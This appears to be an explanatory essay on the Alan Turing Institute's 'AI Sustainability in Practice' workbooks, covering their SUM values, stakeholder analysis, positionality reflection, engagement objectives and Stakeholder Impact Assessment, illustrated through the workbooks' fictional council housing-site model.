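# The "AI Sustainability in Practice" Workbooks by Leslie, Perini and Colleagues: Stakeholder Engagement and Impact Assessment

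## The workbooks, their authors and their four values

*AI Sustainability in Practice* is a pair of training workbooks from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. They teach public-sector teams to consider an AI project's possible effects on people before and during its development and after it goes into use. In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2023), Leslie, Rincón and colleagues explain which values to judge a project by, whom it may affect and how much say those people should have. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) applies the same values to design, development and deployment, mainly through the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA), a documented evaluation of possible harms and benefits that a team repeats over the project's life. Both workbooks are dated 2023, and the authors posted them to the preprint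 server arXiv in February 2024.

David Leslie, who directs the Alan Turing Institute's research on ethics and responsible innovation, is the first of thirteen listed authors, none of whom is credited with particular chapters. The institute's page about the programme describes another author, Antonella Perini, as a Research Associate who led its work with outside partners to pilot the material in public-sector organisations. She described the piloting at the programme's launch in November 2023 and named the Ministry of Justice, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office among the partners, according to *AI at a Turning Point*, Queen Mary University of London's report of the event.

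### Origins and readers

The institute set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data-intensive technology. Helen Margetts, one of its directors, recalled at the launch that government then had trouble acquiring technical expertise and wanted a framework for responsible innovation. In 2019 the programme, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service published the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, which Leslie wrote. The National AI Strategy of 2021 made updating and expanding that guidance a "key action", and the institute's team did so between 2021 and 2023.

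The result was a series of eight workbooks, the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme. After an introduction, the series covers sustainability (in two parts), fairness, data stewardship, safety, explainability and accountability. Each topic has a case from one area of public service, such as urban planning for sustainability, healthcare for fairness, and policing and criminal justice for data stewardship. Together, the workbooks make up what the institute calls a Process-Based Governance Framework, a set of steps a team follows to apply ethical principles throughout a project.

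The workbooks are mainly for civil servants. Some act as "AI Ethics Champions" and run workshops for their colleagues, who attend as participants. Each workbook therefore comes in an annotated version for facilitators, with timings, instructions and suggested answers, and a plain version for participants. Neither role requires a technical background, and the launch discussion suggests why. Claire Lesko of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that some local authorities had not at first realised that AI was in use within their remit. Rebeka Wilson of the Local Government Association spoke of capability gaps and a risk-averse culture in councils, and praised the workbooks for their plain language.

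The Ministry of Justice helped the authors test the activities in Part One and review its content. Smera Jayadeva, another co-author, said at the launch that feedback from participants in the pilot workshops was central to the programme's design. The launch report gives no figures on the pilots and no information on whether participants later ran a project differently. The pilots are evidence that the authors tried the exercises on the intended audience and listened to its feedback, but they do not measure the exercises' effect.

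### Where the programme stands

By 12 December 2023 the Alan Turing Institute had published four of the eight workbooks and was planning a digital platform, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*. The platform was online by 20 March 2024, the date of the institute's *Accessibility Statement*, which describes a website that repeats the content of the original PDFs in a more accessible form. In 2026 the institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* site still offered all eight modules for free.

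There is less evidence of use. Leslie said in 2023 that the 2019 guidance was widely used, but he was speaking as an author, and about the older document. The evidence for the workbooks themselves is the Data and AI Ethics Community's *An Alan Turing Institute workshop on AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, which announced a one-hour online session for 27 February 2025, open only to public-sector staff, with an overview of the framework and a short group exercise. The announcement shows little more than that public servants could sign up for the training.

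The institute has since changed direction. Horton's *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported a new research programme covering defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. According to Computer Weekly, 78 research projects were closed, spun out or completed as a result of the refocus; it is not clear whether the workbook programme was among them. A review by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, concluded that "significant change is needed", and UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called for a plan by September 2026. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" after a turbulent period.

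Public-sector ethics is not one of the three new areas. The newest dated item on the Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts* page is from February 2025, the month of the workshop. A council or department can still download and use all the material. It is less clear whether anyone at the institute is still revising the workbooks in response to readers, as the authors intended.

### Sustainability and the SUM Values

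In the workbooks, "sustainability" covers more than the electricity an AI system uses and the carbon it emits. According to The Embassy of Good Science's summary, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, a system's sustainability depends on whether its project team can keep up a "continuous sensitivity" to its real-world effects. A single assessment at the start of a project, however good, does not meet that standard. The environment is one concern among others, and the authors ask teams to look after "biospheric wellbeing" and to consider future generations.

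Leslie and colleagues propose four SUM Values for teams to consider throughout a project: Respect, Connect, Care and Protect. They are called SUM Values because they are meant to "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible innovation. Teams use them as a shared vocabulary for discussing whether a project is ethically permissible and, if it is, what could go wrong.

The authors base the four values on harms rather than on a moral theory, because they accept that values vary with history and context and that no fixed list would win everyone's agreement in a plural society. They find a precedent in human rights and bioethics, the two traditions from which AI ethics draws most of its language. Both developed their principles in response to injuries that people had already suffered. Human rights grew out of efforts to redress the genocides of the mid-twentieth century. Bioethics, the study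 of the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, took shape after abusive experiments on people were exposed in the 1960s and 1970s. These included the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose subjects had not known of the experiment or consented to it.

The authors list four such hazards for AI. Automated systems in social services, and techniques that nudge behaviour, may weaken people's ability to run their own lives. Automation may also cut human contact, so that people feel "reduced to statistics". Bad data, poor design or deliberate misuse may produce dangerous results, and the authors' examples range from measurement errors in a dataset to someone using a powerful model to make bioweapons. Finally, a model makes accurate predictions by reproducing patterns in past data, including discriminatory ones.

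Each hazard leads to an ethical concern, and each concern to a value. The authors illustrate them with a hypothetical case in which psychiatrists use an AI system that analyses a patient's speech and recommends follow-up questions or actions.

| Hazard | Concern | Value | What could go wrong in the psychiatric case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Agency | Respect the dignity of individual persons | The patient is not comfortable with automatic analysis of their speech |
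| Loss of connection and empathy | Interaction | Connect with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively | The system spoils the conversation between patient and psychiatrist |
| Poor or hazardous outcomes | Wellbeing | Care for the wellbeing of each and all | Poor or unrepresentative training data leads to errors that harm the patient |
| Bias and injustice | Justice | Protect social values, justice and the public interest | Data from one part of the population leads to discrimination against others |

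The four problems in this example need different remedies. Better training data might fix the failures of Care and Protect. But even a system that made no mistakes could violate Respect if the patient did not want it in the room, and Connect if the psychiatrist spent the session reading its prompts. Care and Protect are harder to separate, since unrepresentative data can cause both failures. Under Care, the team asks whether errors hurt the patient, and under Protect, whether they affect some groups more than others.

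Three of the four values clearly derive from the main principles of bioethics, which the authors list as respect for autonomy, protection from harm, concern for wellbeing, and just treatment. Respect draws on the first, Care on the second and third, and Protect on the fourth. Connect has no counterpart among them. Its closest match is the human-rights principle that everyone may take part freely in the life of the community, which the authors stretch to cover the bond between doctor and patient as well as the public's part in designing AI.

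A sceptic could also object that a list of harms already depends on values. Counting nudging as a hazard, for example, assumes that people should make their own choices. The authors have a partial reply, which is that dozens of ethics frameworks from universities, governments, companies and charities have converged on similar values. But they add that bioethics and human rights laid the groundwork for those frameworks, so the agreement may come as much from shared sources as from independent judgement. This matters less for a training workbook than for a treatise, because a planning team needs a common vocabulary for its disagreements, and the four values can supply one even if their foundations are open to dispute. The values do not settle those disagreements, and the authors acknowledge that they may conflict with one another.

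### Whose interests count

To apply the values, a team must know whom its project may affect. The workbooks define a *stakeholder* as an individual or group that has interests or rights that an organisation's decisions may affect, the power to influence those decisions, or characteristics that put it at an advantage or make it vulnerable. This definition includes both a property developer and a homeless applicant, but the workbooks concentrate on the affected communities.

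Two further terms help a team notice vulnerability. *Protected characteristics* are the nine traits on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination: race, sex, age, sexual orientation, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. A *vulnerability factor* is anything else that exposes a person to harm from the project, such as poverty or living in an overcrowded flat. The second category matters because a team that checked only the statutory list would miss people whose circumstances make them vulnerable.

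*Salience* is the weight a stakeholder carries in the analysis. It rises with the legitimate interests, rights or vulnerabilities that the project could affect, the stakeholder's influence over the project, and the urgency of their claims. The authors join these conditions with "or", so influence alone can make a stakeholder salient. A team therefore has to take care that powerful stakeholders do not crowd out those with the most to lose.

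The team writes its findings into a Project Summary Report (PS Report), along with a reflection on its own standpoint and a decision on how far to involve stakeholders. The first version draws on internal documents and desk research, and determines who takes part in the first SIA and how. The team then updates the PS Report with what it learns from that assessment, and the revised report sets the terms for the next SIA.

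### The housing case

In both workbooks, participants practise these methods on the same invented case. Leslie and colleagues say their cases draw on real kinds of public-sector use but do not refer to any specific AI project, and they tell participants to make up something reasonable where information is missing. Because the case is a teaching exercise, its events are not evidence of how such a system would perform or whether the methods work.

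Participants play the planning authority of a fictional borough in a housing crisis. About half the residents rent, 60% of them from private landlords, and rents are becoming unaffordable. In three years, applications from homeless people have risen by 25% and the number of households in temporary accommodation by 53%. The council has a ten-year plan for 10,000 new homes, half of them affordable, and offers subsidies to residential buildings where half the homes are affordable. The plan would double the number of homes in the borough, which implies a very small borough, but the figures are made up.

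Under the current procedure, developers, landowners and estate agents propose a limited number of sites. Planners review these by hand and hold a public consultation on those that pass. This process can take ten months. Planners then review each building application on an accepted site and consult the neighbours, which takes up to three months.

The council suggests a machine-learning model that would classify every site in the area, including council buildings and private plots that nobody has put forward, as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would review the sites classed as suitable and submit them to a three-month public consultation. Accepted sites would appear on a digital map, already approved for development. The council would then check individual applications only against building standards, within two working weeks, and would no longer consult the neighbours on them.

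The proposal combines two changes that a council could make separately. It introduces a model, which widens the search for land, and it ends neighbour consultation, which saves time but is a procedural decision that using the model does not require. Planners also review only the sites classed as suitable, so the procedure includes no check for good sites that the model wrongly rejects.

To start the discussion, participants receive invented press cuttings and social media posts about other councils that have used the model. A columnist praises it for bringing affordable homes to people who desperately need them, which the authors label Care. Elsewhere, the model has picked a community garden as the best place for flats, 100 of them affordable, and neighbours protest that they did not know of the plan and can no longer refuse it. The authors label this Respect and Connect. An environmentalist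 also appeals to Care when complaining about the loss of green space, so the same value appears on both sides of the argument about building.

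## Finding who is affected and deciding how far to involve them

Leslie and colleagues set out a Stakeholder Engagement Process (SEP) for planning how to involve people in a project. The team scopes the project and analyses its stakeholders, reflects on its own standpoint, and then decides how much say stakeholders will have and how to engage them. It first does this during project planning, before building anything.

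### Scoping the project

Scoping has four sub-steps. In the first, the team describes the system, its setting and its data. In the PS Report template, the team estimates how many people the system would affect if it grew as planned, names any parts that an outside supplier would build, and states whether a person will check the output before anyone acts on it.

In the housing case, the question about data is the most revealing. According to *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, the model would learn from sites that the council has already accepted for housing and an equal number that it has not allocated. It would treat the unallocated sites as unsuitable, although perhaps nobody ever proposed them. A team that wrote this down at the start would have a reason to doubt the labels.

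Next, the team lists everyone who may affect the project or be affected by it, and notes their protected characteristics and vulnerability factors. It then considers how the system could affect each of the SUM Values, both in normal use and if it failed or someone used it for another purpose. In the last sub-step, the team judges each group's salience.

Workshop participants practise on short profiles of invented residents and council staff. Three of them show how differently one project can affect people:

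- Terry, 27, works in a corner shop. He grew up on a council estate that was demolished to make way for mixed-income homes, now rents a room privately, and doubts that he can afford to stay in the neighbourhood.
- Ali, 17, lives with his family in a rented house and helps to run the community garden nearby. He worries that developers are taking the area's green spaces.
- Tom, 59, inherited a portfolio of commercial properties. Some of his tenants have missed rent or gone bankrupt, and he wants to sell part of the portfolio.

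The suggested answers for facilitators list only possible harms for Terry and Ali. The model could raise Terry's rent by attracting mixed-income development, and it could class Ali's garden as a suitable site. The answers list only a possible benefit for Tom, who would find it easier to sell.

This oversimplifies at least Terry's case. He is struggling to pay his rent, and half of the planned homes are supposed to be affordable. A team could not tell from his profile whether he would gain, because that depends on what "affordable" means and who gets the homes. The answers also list "local community member" as his only vulnerability factor, although the facilitators' notes include economic disadvantage as one.

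Tom's profile helps teams avoid the opposite mistake. He is a black immigrant, so a team that counted only protected characteristics would rate him at least as vulnerable as Terry. The template also has a question about power between stakeholder groups, and George's profile is relevant to it because he rents the premises of his restaurant. If the model marked a high-street building as suitable for housing, an owner like Tom could sell it at a profit, while a tenant like George could lose his business.

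### Does influence make someone a priority?

Leslie and colleagues take their definition of salience from a 1997 article by Mitchell, Agle and Wood, who explained which stakeholders matter to a firm's managers in terms of power, legitimacy and urgency. The workbooks add rights and vulnerabilities to this list, but influence alone is still enough to make a stakeholder salient. That makes sense in a theory of whom managers notice, but it is less obviously right as a guide to whom a council should protect.

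In the prioritisation exercise, participants instead look for the people with the greatest needs, those most vulnerable to severe harm, and those with *limited* influence on the project. The table applies both tests to the three profiles. The workbooks give no ratings, so those in the table are a plausible reading of each profile's circumstances.

| Profile | What is at stake | Influence | Urgency | Salient under the definition? | A priority in the exercise? |
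|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terry | His place in the neighbourhood | Little | High, because he is already struggling to pay | Yes | Yes |
| Ali | The garden he helps to run | Little alone, some through the garden's volunteers | High once the model selects the site | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | A profitable sale | Considerable, because he can offer or withhold sites | Moderate | Yes | No |

The two tests are compatible if a team decides whom to study by their influence and whom to put first by their need. Tom belongs in the analysis because his decisions could change the outcome for everyone else, but that doesn't mean his profit deserves as much weight as Terry's home. The template fits this reading because the team records which groups have influence and which have little, and considers how either could affect the distribution of benefits and risks. According to *AI Sustainability in Practice Part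 Two*, the team also checks at the first SIA that its salient groups are those likely to be most "impacted, vulnerable, or marginalised".

But the authors do not spell out the distinction, and they use "salient" in both senses. A team that applied the definition literally could rank a landowner above his tenants and believe it had followed the method. Separate entries for influence and need in the PS Report would avoid this.

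### The team's own standpoint

Every judgement so far has come from the team, so the second step of the workbooks' SEP is a reflection on *positionality*, the way people's backgrounds and institutional positions shape what they notice and how they judge. Team members fill in a matrix with four parts:

- personal characteristics, such as age, ethnicity, disability, religion, sexuality and first language
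- education, training and work history
- socioeconomic history, from childhood circumstances to present status and aspirations
- the institution and the team, including who holds authority and whether members can voice objections

For each part, they consider whether it has been a source of advantage or disadvantage, and how it influences their ability to understand the people the project may affect. The notes for facilitators include a table that lists white and British people as advantaged, and ethnic minorities and non-British people as disadvantaged. By that table alone, Tom would count as disadvantaged on two counts. His property appears only under socioeconomic history, which is a good reason to fill in the whole matrix.

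In the workshop, participants complete the matrix for the fictional council team. Alex leads planning, has six years' experience at the council and wants to involve the community. Mia, a data scientist, is eager to use machine learning in council services. Michael, the product manager, proposed the project and hopes to move his career into AI. Participants then sort their observations on a picture of a hot-air balloon. The hot air represents strengths, the sandbags represent limitations, and a separate space is for viewpoints the team lacks.

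Alex's knowledge of site selection would count as hot air. The sandbags would include Michael's career interest in the project and the fact that Alex and Mia live in other boroughs. Nobody on the team is on the housing register or in emergency accommodation, so the team should list those viewpoints as missing and try to obtain them through engagement.

Recruiting a more diverse team would fill some of these gaps, but Leslie and colleagues warn against relying on it. They write that a team is "unlikely to meaningfully integrate" what its members from marginalised groups know if those members all hold junior posts and have no authority to make decisions. The matrix therefore includes the institution as well as the individuals.

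#### Can people see their own blind spots?

Researchers have argued about a similar practice in academic publishing, where some journals encourage or require authors to describe their positionality. The most direct criticism is in *Positionality and Its Problems*, a 2023 article by Savolainen, Casey and McBrayer. It mainly argues that a person's account of their own bias suffers from the same bias. One of the three wrote in UnHerd (2023) that we can try to be open about our blind spots, but "by definition, we can never see them". The three also argue that science reduces bias through collective scrutiny, whatever the biographies of individual scholars, and that personal disclosures undermine the norms that keep research impartial.

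Defenders reply that a positionality statement can be useful without disclosing everything. *Positionality statements in science* compares it to a description of the instruments in an experiment. An ethnographer's field notes record only a small part of what happened, so readers need to know who selected it. Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, extend this to quantitative work, because someone always has to choose the samples, categories and comparisons. They concede that many statements list the researcher's identities without explaining how they affected the research.

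The objection about blind spots has some force against the balloon exercise, but less than against a published statement. People can often identify an experience they have not had. Alex can write down that nobody on his team has lived in an emergency shelter without knowing what that is like. The exercise cannot find a gap that nobody has thought of, and the critics are right that the remedy for this is scrutiny by others. Academics have rival researchers to scrutinise their work, but the only people available to do this for a council team may be the stakeholders it decides to involve.

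*Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* (2024) contends that researchers who publicly acknowledge their privilege may be making "hidden power moves" that restore their authority over people of colour. A council team could do something similar by recording its limitations in the PS Report and then carrying on as before. The reflection is worth the time only if it changes whom the team involves or how much say those people have.

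### Choosing an objective and a method

In the third step of the workbooks' SEP, the team sets an engagement objective, which is the degree of say that stakeholders will have, in proportion to the project's risks and the gaps in the team's own standpoint. A system that is not critical to safety, does not directly affect people's lives and uses no sensitive data may need less engagement, while missing viewpoints are a reason for more engagement. Two councils with identical projects could therefore set different objectives if one team knew the affected communities much better than the other.

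There are four objectives. Under *Inform*, the team tells stakeholders what it has decided. Under *Consult*, stakeholders comment on topics the team has chosen, and the team considers their views. Under *Partner*, the team and stakeholders choose the topics and make the decisions together. Under *Empower*, stakeholders gather their own information, set the agenda and decide. For an SIA, the team would respectively publish the assessment, invite feedback on it, write it jointly with stakeholders, or help them carry out their own.

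The team chooses an engagement method only after this step. The choice depends on what stakeholders need to take part and what resources the organisation has. The table gives one method for each objective, with strengths and weaknesses from the workbooks.

| Objective | Who sets the agenda? | Who decides? | A suitable method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The team | The team | Letters by post | Reach people without internet access | Slow, which makes further engagement harder |
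| Consult | The team | The team, after considering people's views | Online survey | Cheap and easy to send to many people | The questions may prejudge the issue, and people who are offline cannot answer |
| Partner | Both | Both | Focus group | Produces detailed information and ideas the team had not expected | Peer pressure and more powerful participants can steer it |
| Empower | Stakeholders | Stakeholders | Citizens' jury of 12 to 24 people, meeting for two to seven days | Produces detailed information and can strengthen jurors' sense of democratic agency | Difficult to facilitate, and too small to capture the full range of opinion |

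Other methods fall in between. Interviews by phone or on the doorstep let people raise concerns more freely than a survey does, but they take time and some residents find them intrusive. A citizens' panel or assembly can include dozens or thousands of people and represent a whole town, though organisers have to keep renewing its membership.

The same engagement method can serve different objectives. The authors list focus groups under both Consult and Partner, and citizens' juries under Inform, Partner and Empower. In their example of a city that wants to use AI to improve its bus routes, residents in a focus group count as partners because they help choose which impacts the authority will examine. If officials had already chosen the impacts, the same focus group would only count as consultation.

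Practical limits can also keep a team from meeting a well-chosen objective. Terry may be unable to give up several days' pay for a citizens' jury, and a parent may need childcare. The authors suggest offering compensation, transport and materials written for the participants. If the team still lacks the money or time for the engagement that the risks call for, they ask it to record how it balanced the risks against these limits, and why. Others can then challenge the compromise, but the people left out will still have had no say.

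The four objectives resemble Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which planners still use. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes the lowest rungs as non-participation that manages dissent, the middle ones as tokenistic, and the highest as giving citizens a share of power or control. Inform and Consult belong on the tokenistic middle rungs, and Partner and Empower near the top.

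Leslie and colleagues differ from Arnstein mainly in how they judge the lower levels. Arnstein holds that people who can comment but not decide lack power, however minor the matter, while Leslie and colleagues hold that informing people can be an adequate response to a low-risk project. Their position is easier to defend for a tool that sorts a council's internal post than for one that decides where to build. It also depends heavily on someone rating the risk correctly.

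### The team rates the risk before it hears from anyone

In the workbooks' SEP, the team carries out the first round internally and uses the result to decide how much outsiders will be able to correct it. The authors accept that the team's view is partial, so they ask for a positionality reflection. Yet a team that overlooked a serious harm would also tend to choose a weak form of engagement, and so might never learn of its mistake. *The urban right to AI* argues that participation has to begin upstream, when the important judgements are made.

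A team may overlook people whose connection with a system is indirect. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) is about such groups, including data contributors and activists. In the housing case, a desk exercise would probably find the neighbours of a proposed site. It might miss the people who use a garden but live elsewhere.

The workbooks contain a partial answer. Missing viewpoints are a reason for more engagement even when the risk looks low, and the team reconsiders both the stakeholders and the objective at each SIA. Residents could use the first assessment to point out what the team had missed if it began with Consult. If it began with Inform, they could read the published assessment, but the team would have no duty to ask for their views, so the process works better for correcting a small first mistake than a large one.

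This weakness is hard to see in the exercise, because if workshop participants recommend Inform or Consult, the fictional council overrules them. It considers the social impact significant and requires them to partner with stakeholders. A real team may have nobody above it to catch the error. The simplest remedy is to show the draft list of stakeholders and the risk rating to a few tenants' groups or advice charities before choosing an objective. Leslie and colleagues allow for this, since their options include community-led work from the earliest stages of identifying stakeholders, but they do not make it the default.

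### When engagement leaves the decision where it was

Even early engagement may not affect the outcome. The workbooks warn that it can become a set of "cosmetic tools employed to legitimate projects", or a one-way flow of information that serves as public relations. As a safeguard, they ask the team to write down a precise objective, so that others can compare what was promised with what stakeholders were able to do.

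Researchers often call the problem "participation-washing". According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), which is about whose values should shape language models, the term can describe an appearance of inclusion that hides cheap or unpaid labour and gives communities no real influence. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how AI projects recruit participants, describes critics' fear that designers will manufacture consent for decisions they have made undemocratically. Both papers draw on earlier work by Sloane and colleagues, so they are better evidence that researchers still make this argument than that the abuse is common.

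*ONION* (2025), a paper on involving people in database design, distinguishes between participation as work, as advice without any power to decide, and as a way of correcting an imbalance of power. An organiser can present advice or free labour as if it were a transfer of power. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, adds that such pseudo-participation can strengthen the existing authority by making it look legitimate.

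The housing case shows how easily this could happen even with good intentions. Under Empower, stakeholders are supposed to decide whether the project is justifiable. But the workshop team can only recommend that objective to the council, which approves it and chooses a citizens' panel as the method. After the first SIA, the council, not the panel, decides to go ahead with an amended project, though the panel may have influenced the decision.

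There is a good argument for leaving the decision with the council. Voters can remove councillors, but a panel is accountable to nobody, and people across the borough who need homes have as strong a claim to be heard as the residents who attend. The assessment also had some effect, since the council amended the proposal to restore consultation with neighbours. None of this justifies the name Empower, however. If the council always intended to keep the final say, it should have offered Partner or Consult and told the panel which decisions were still open.

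Written objectives would make such a mismatch visible, but they would not give residents a way to correct it. For that, *The urban right to AI* proposes rights to audit a system and contest its results, along with agreed conditions under which work must pause. In the housing case, the council could agree in advance that if the panel objected, a site such as Ali's garden would stay off the public map until the council had replied in writing.

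## The Stakeholder Impact Assessment and when to repeat it

Once a team has decided whom to involve and how, it carries out the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA). Team members, with stakeholders where appropriate, answer a written set of questions during design, again after training and testing the model, and then repeatedly while the system is in use.

UK public bodies already carry out two assessments that are narrower than the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA). In a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA), they examine whether a project's use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Data protection law requires a DPIA when this use is likely to put people at high risk. An Equality Impact Assessment (EIA) helps an authority meet its equality duties, particularly on race, gender and disability. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part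 Two* describes both as "obligatory" and presents the SIA as a supplement.

In the housing case, a DPIA might have little to examine, because most of the model's data would describe land and buildings. An EIA could pick up a bias against neighbourhoods where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. But neither assessment is the obvious place to discuss whether the council needs a model at all, or how trust between residents and planners would change when neighbours lose their say.

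### What the team has to answer

The design section of the template is by far the longest, and it starts with the question of whether to build anything. The team compares an AI system with the tools and procedures it already has, taking into account users' needs, the available data, its resources and the nature of the policy problem. Few organisations seem to do this formally. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, and most reported no specific process for deciding whether to go ahead. In the housing case, the comparison would show that a model could speed up the search for sites, which planners now do by hand, but would not reduce the time they spend consulting neighbours on each application.

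The team then considers whether the definition of the *target variable*, the outcome the model predicts, is fair and reflects the project's purpose. The council wants affordable homes that improve residents' lives, but the model would predict "suitability", which in practice means similarity to sites the council has accepted before. A site could be suitable in this sense and still end up with homes that nobody in temporary accommodation can afford.

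The team then considers effects on individuals, including their ability to make free and informed decisions, their health and safety, and their privacy. Twelve more questions cover relationships, society and the biosphere, including discrimination, social cohesion, participation in public affairs and the right to a remedy. Only one mentions the planet and future generations, and a question about discriminatory harassment appears twice, word for word. A housing team would find no questions about green space or flooding and would have to add them in the next part, where it writes its own questions about the sector and the use case.

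The other two sections are much shorter.

| Section | When the team completes it | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | While planning the project and defining the problem | Should we build this, what should it predict, whom could it affect, and does the PS Report need to change? |
| Development | After training, testing and validating the model | Do the model's objective, design and test results still match the first assessment? Are there new concerns? |
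| Deployment | Repeatedly, once the system is in use | What has gone wrong, how can we put it right, and does the model need retraining? |

In the development and deployment sections, the team also sets dates for public consultation and for the next assessment. The authors give no standard interval, because they want the timing to depend on the scale of the possible impact.

The SIA also has no pass mark, whereas the Canadian government's assessment tool turns answers into a score that determines which safeguards a system's owners must adopt. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had students try several templates and found drawbacks in both designs. Some students could not understand how the Canadian tool calculated its score. Another template, from Microsoft, was more open-ended, and one student said the result depended heavily on the reliability and creativity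 of whoever filled it in.

Open questions suit the SIA because it is meant to get people to discuss a project, but they also let a team write down a serious harm and carry on. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) proposed that developers complete an impact assessment as part of applying for access to an NHS database of medical images, which would let the body that controls the data hold them to it. A team using the SIA faces no such check unless its own organisation provides one.

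### Weighing values that conflict

Answering these questions will often reveal that a project serves one value at the expense of another. The authors offer two approaches from moral philosophy. In the *consequences-based* approach, the right action is the one with the best results, so it makes sense to lie to a murderer to protect the person hiding in your cellar. In the *principles-based* approach, it is the one that follows a rule everyone could adopt, even if breaking the rule would produce a better result. Taking credit for a colleague's work to get promoted is wrong under this approach.

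*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* applies both approaches to a system that speeds up housing but ends the consultations through which residents and council staff talk and build trust. The benefit of more homes might outweigh the damage to social cohesion if the system is judged by its consequences, but the damage might still be unacceptable on principle, however many homes the council gained.

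"AI Sustainability in Practice" does not say which judgement is correct. Its notes for facilitators suggest giving priority to consequences when the benefits are great enough, and to principles when they protect something like "a cherished right". But people who disagree about the housing model are likely to disagree about how great the benefit is and whether neighbours have a right to be heard. The method helps them structure this disagreement but gives them no rule for settling it.

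Assigning one approach to each side can also tilt the discussion. Hayley, who lives with her family of five in an overcrowded flat, could argue that a decent home is a matter of principle. Neighbours could defend consultation by its consequences, because they may know something about a site that the planners don't. A team should therefore apply both approaches to both sides.

The team should also check whether it has to choose between speed and consultation, since the council could use the model and still consult neighbours. Part of the promised speed comes from a rule that an application counts as approved if the council does not reply within two working weeks. The team could estimate how much time each of these changes saves before giving up any consultation.

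#### Deliberation and power

Where a conflict remains, *AI Sustainability in Practice* recommends resolving it through deliberation and sets out conditions for doing this well. Participants should consider everyone's interests impartially, mean what they say and argue consistently. Nobody should coerce anyone, and everyone should have an equal opportunity to speak. The discussion should be open to anyone whose interests are at stake and who could help others understand the issue.

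The authors acknowledge that real discussions rarely meet these conditions, because powerful people steer them and differences in education put some participants at a disadvantage. They ask teams to look for and reduce these imbalances, for example with training or technical resources. In a discussion of the housing model, Mia understands the algorithm and Tom understands the property market. Nick, who is in emergency accommodation and afraid of harassment in unfamiliar shelters, may need a briefing on both before he can argue with them on equal terms.

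Leslie, Perini and colleagues cite the success of modern science to support their faith in open discussion. The comparison has limits, because scientists who disagree can often run an experiment, while no experiment will show how many flats a community garden is worth. The workshop exercise ends with a vote on whether to develop the system. The vote gives the council a recommendation, but a majority can outvote the people with the most to lose.

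### Why one assessment is not enough

A team's conclusions can soon go out of date even if it deliberated well. The authors give two groups of reasons for this. *Production factors* are choices the team makes while building or running the system, such as redefining the target variable, switching to a more complex algorithm or grouping the data differently. *Environmental factors* are changes outside the system, including new laws, different services, new ways of recording data and shifts in how people behave.

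The workbooks' example of environmental change is children's social care, where some models predict which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. In past data, the risk is higher for children who have had contact with child services before, or whose parents were in foster care. These facts predict risk only as long as the services fail to help. If a reform improves foster care, the children of people who grew up in it will be safer, but a model trained on old records will still mark them as high-risk.

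Suppose that 20 in 100 children of parents who had been in care suffered neglect, compared with 5 in 100 other children. If better care brought the first figure down to 5, both groups would face the same risk, but the old model would still rate the first group's risk as four times as high. Social workers might then investigate families unnecessarily and have less time for children who needed their help.

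An assessment before launch could not have measured the effect of a later reform. Social care also changes at irregular times. Local authorities adjust their thresholds for offering help as demand and budgets change, and they respond to national policy and to Ofsted's inspections of children's services in England. A yearly review could come months too late, so the authors recommend reassessing these models whenever policies, procedures or practices change.

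### How the housing model changes

The housing case illustrates both kinds of change. After the design-phase SIA, the council approves the project with three amendments. First, a "suitable" site that passes the planners' review and public consultation will no longer be approved in advance and will only be open to applications from developers. Second, planners will consult the neighbours on each application. Third, the council will start using the model in a small area and carry out an SIA before each expansion.

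The team then builds the model, a *random forest*, which classifies each site by a majority vote of many decision trees. The team has labelled data on 1,300 sites and uses 1,000 for training and 300 for testing. The authors call this a 70/30 split, but it is closer to 77/23.

During development, the team makes two changes that the first assessment did not cover. A new planning policy allows developers to convert commercial buildings into housing, so the team lets the model class these buildings as suitable. The team also finds that the model produces too few sites because it accepts only those with little green or public space. The team removes the feature that measures this space, and the model then finds more.

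The second change is a change of policy as well as a technical one. The model learned from the council's past decisions, so it presumably avoided green sites because the council had avoided them. The team removed the feature, and with it a preference that planners may have had good reasons for.

#### Should the assessment have stopped the change?

The team reports both changes in its development-phase SIA. It notes that the first assessment did not account for them and promises to "closely monitor potential issues and feedback". It then proceeds to deployment.

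This decision has some merit. The model only suggests sites, and planners, the public and the neighbours can all object before anyone builds. The first deployment covers a small area, and the borough badly needs homes.

Even so, the team should have kept the green-space feature until it had consulted the people who use these spaces. Ali's garden had been part of the case from the beginning, so the risk was foreseeable. Waiting would also have taken little extra work, because the team was already carrying out the assessment with a citizens' jury and could have asked it about the change. The team could have reversed its decision in an afternoon. Monitoring is a good response to a harm that nobody can predict, but here it meant waiting to reconsider the decision until a developer applied to build on a garden.

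The team also reviews its own standpoint too quickly. It recognises that local business owners have become more salient now that the model can select their premises, but concludes that its positionality reflection "remains relevant" because neither the team nor the list of stakeholders has changed. The question in the template is about the *relationship* between the team and its stakeholders, which has changed. Nothing in the profiles of Alex, Mia and Michael suggests that any of them has run a shop on a commercial lease. That gap matters much more now that the model no longer ignores commercial buildings.

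#### What the test results cannot show

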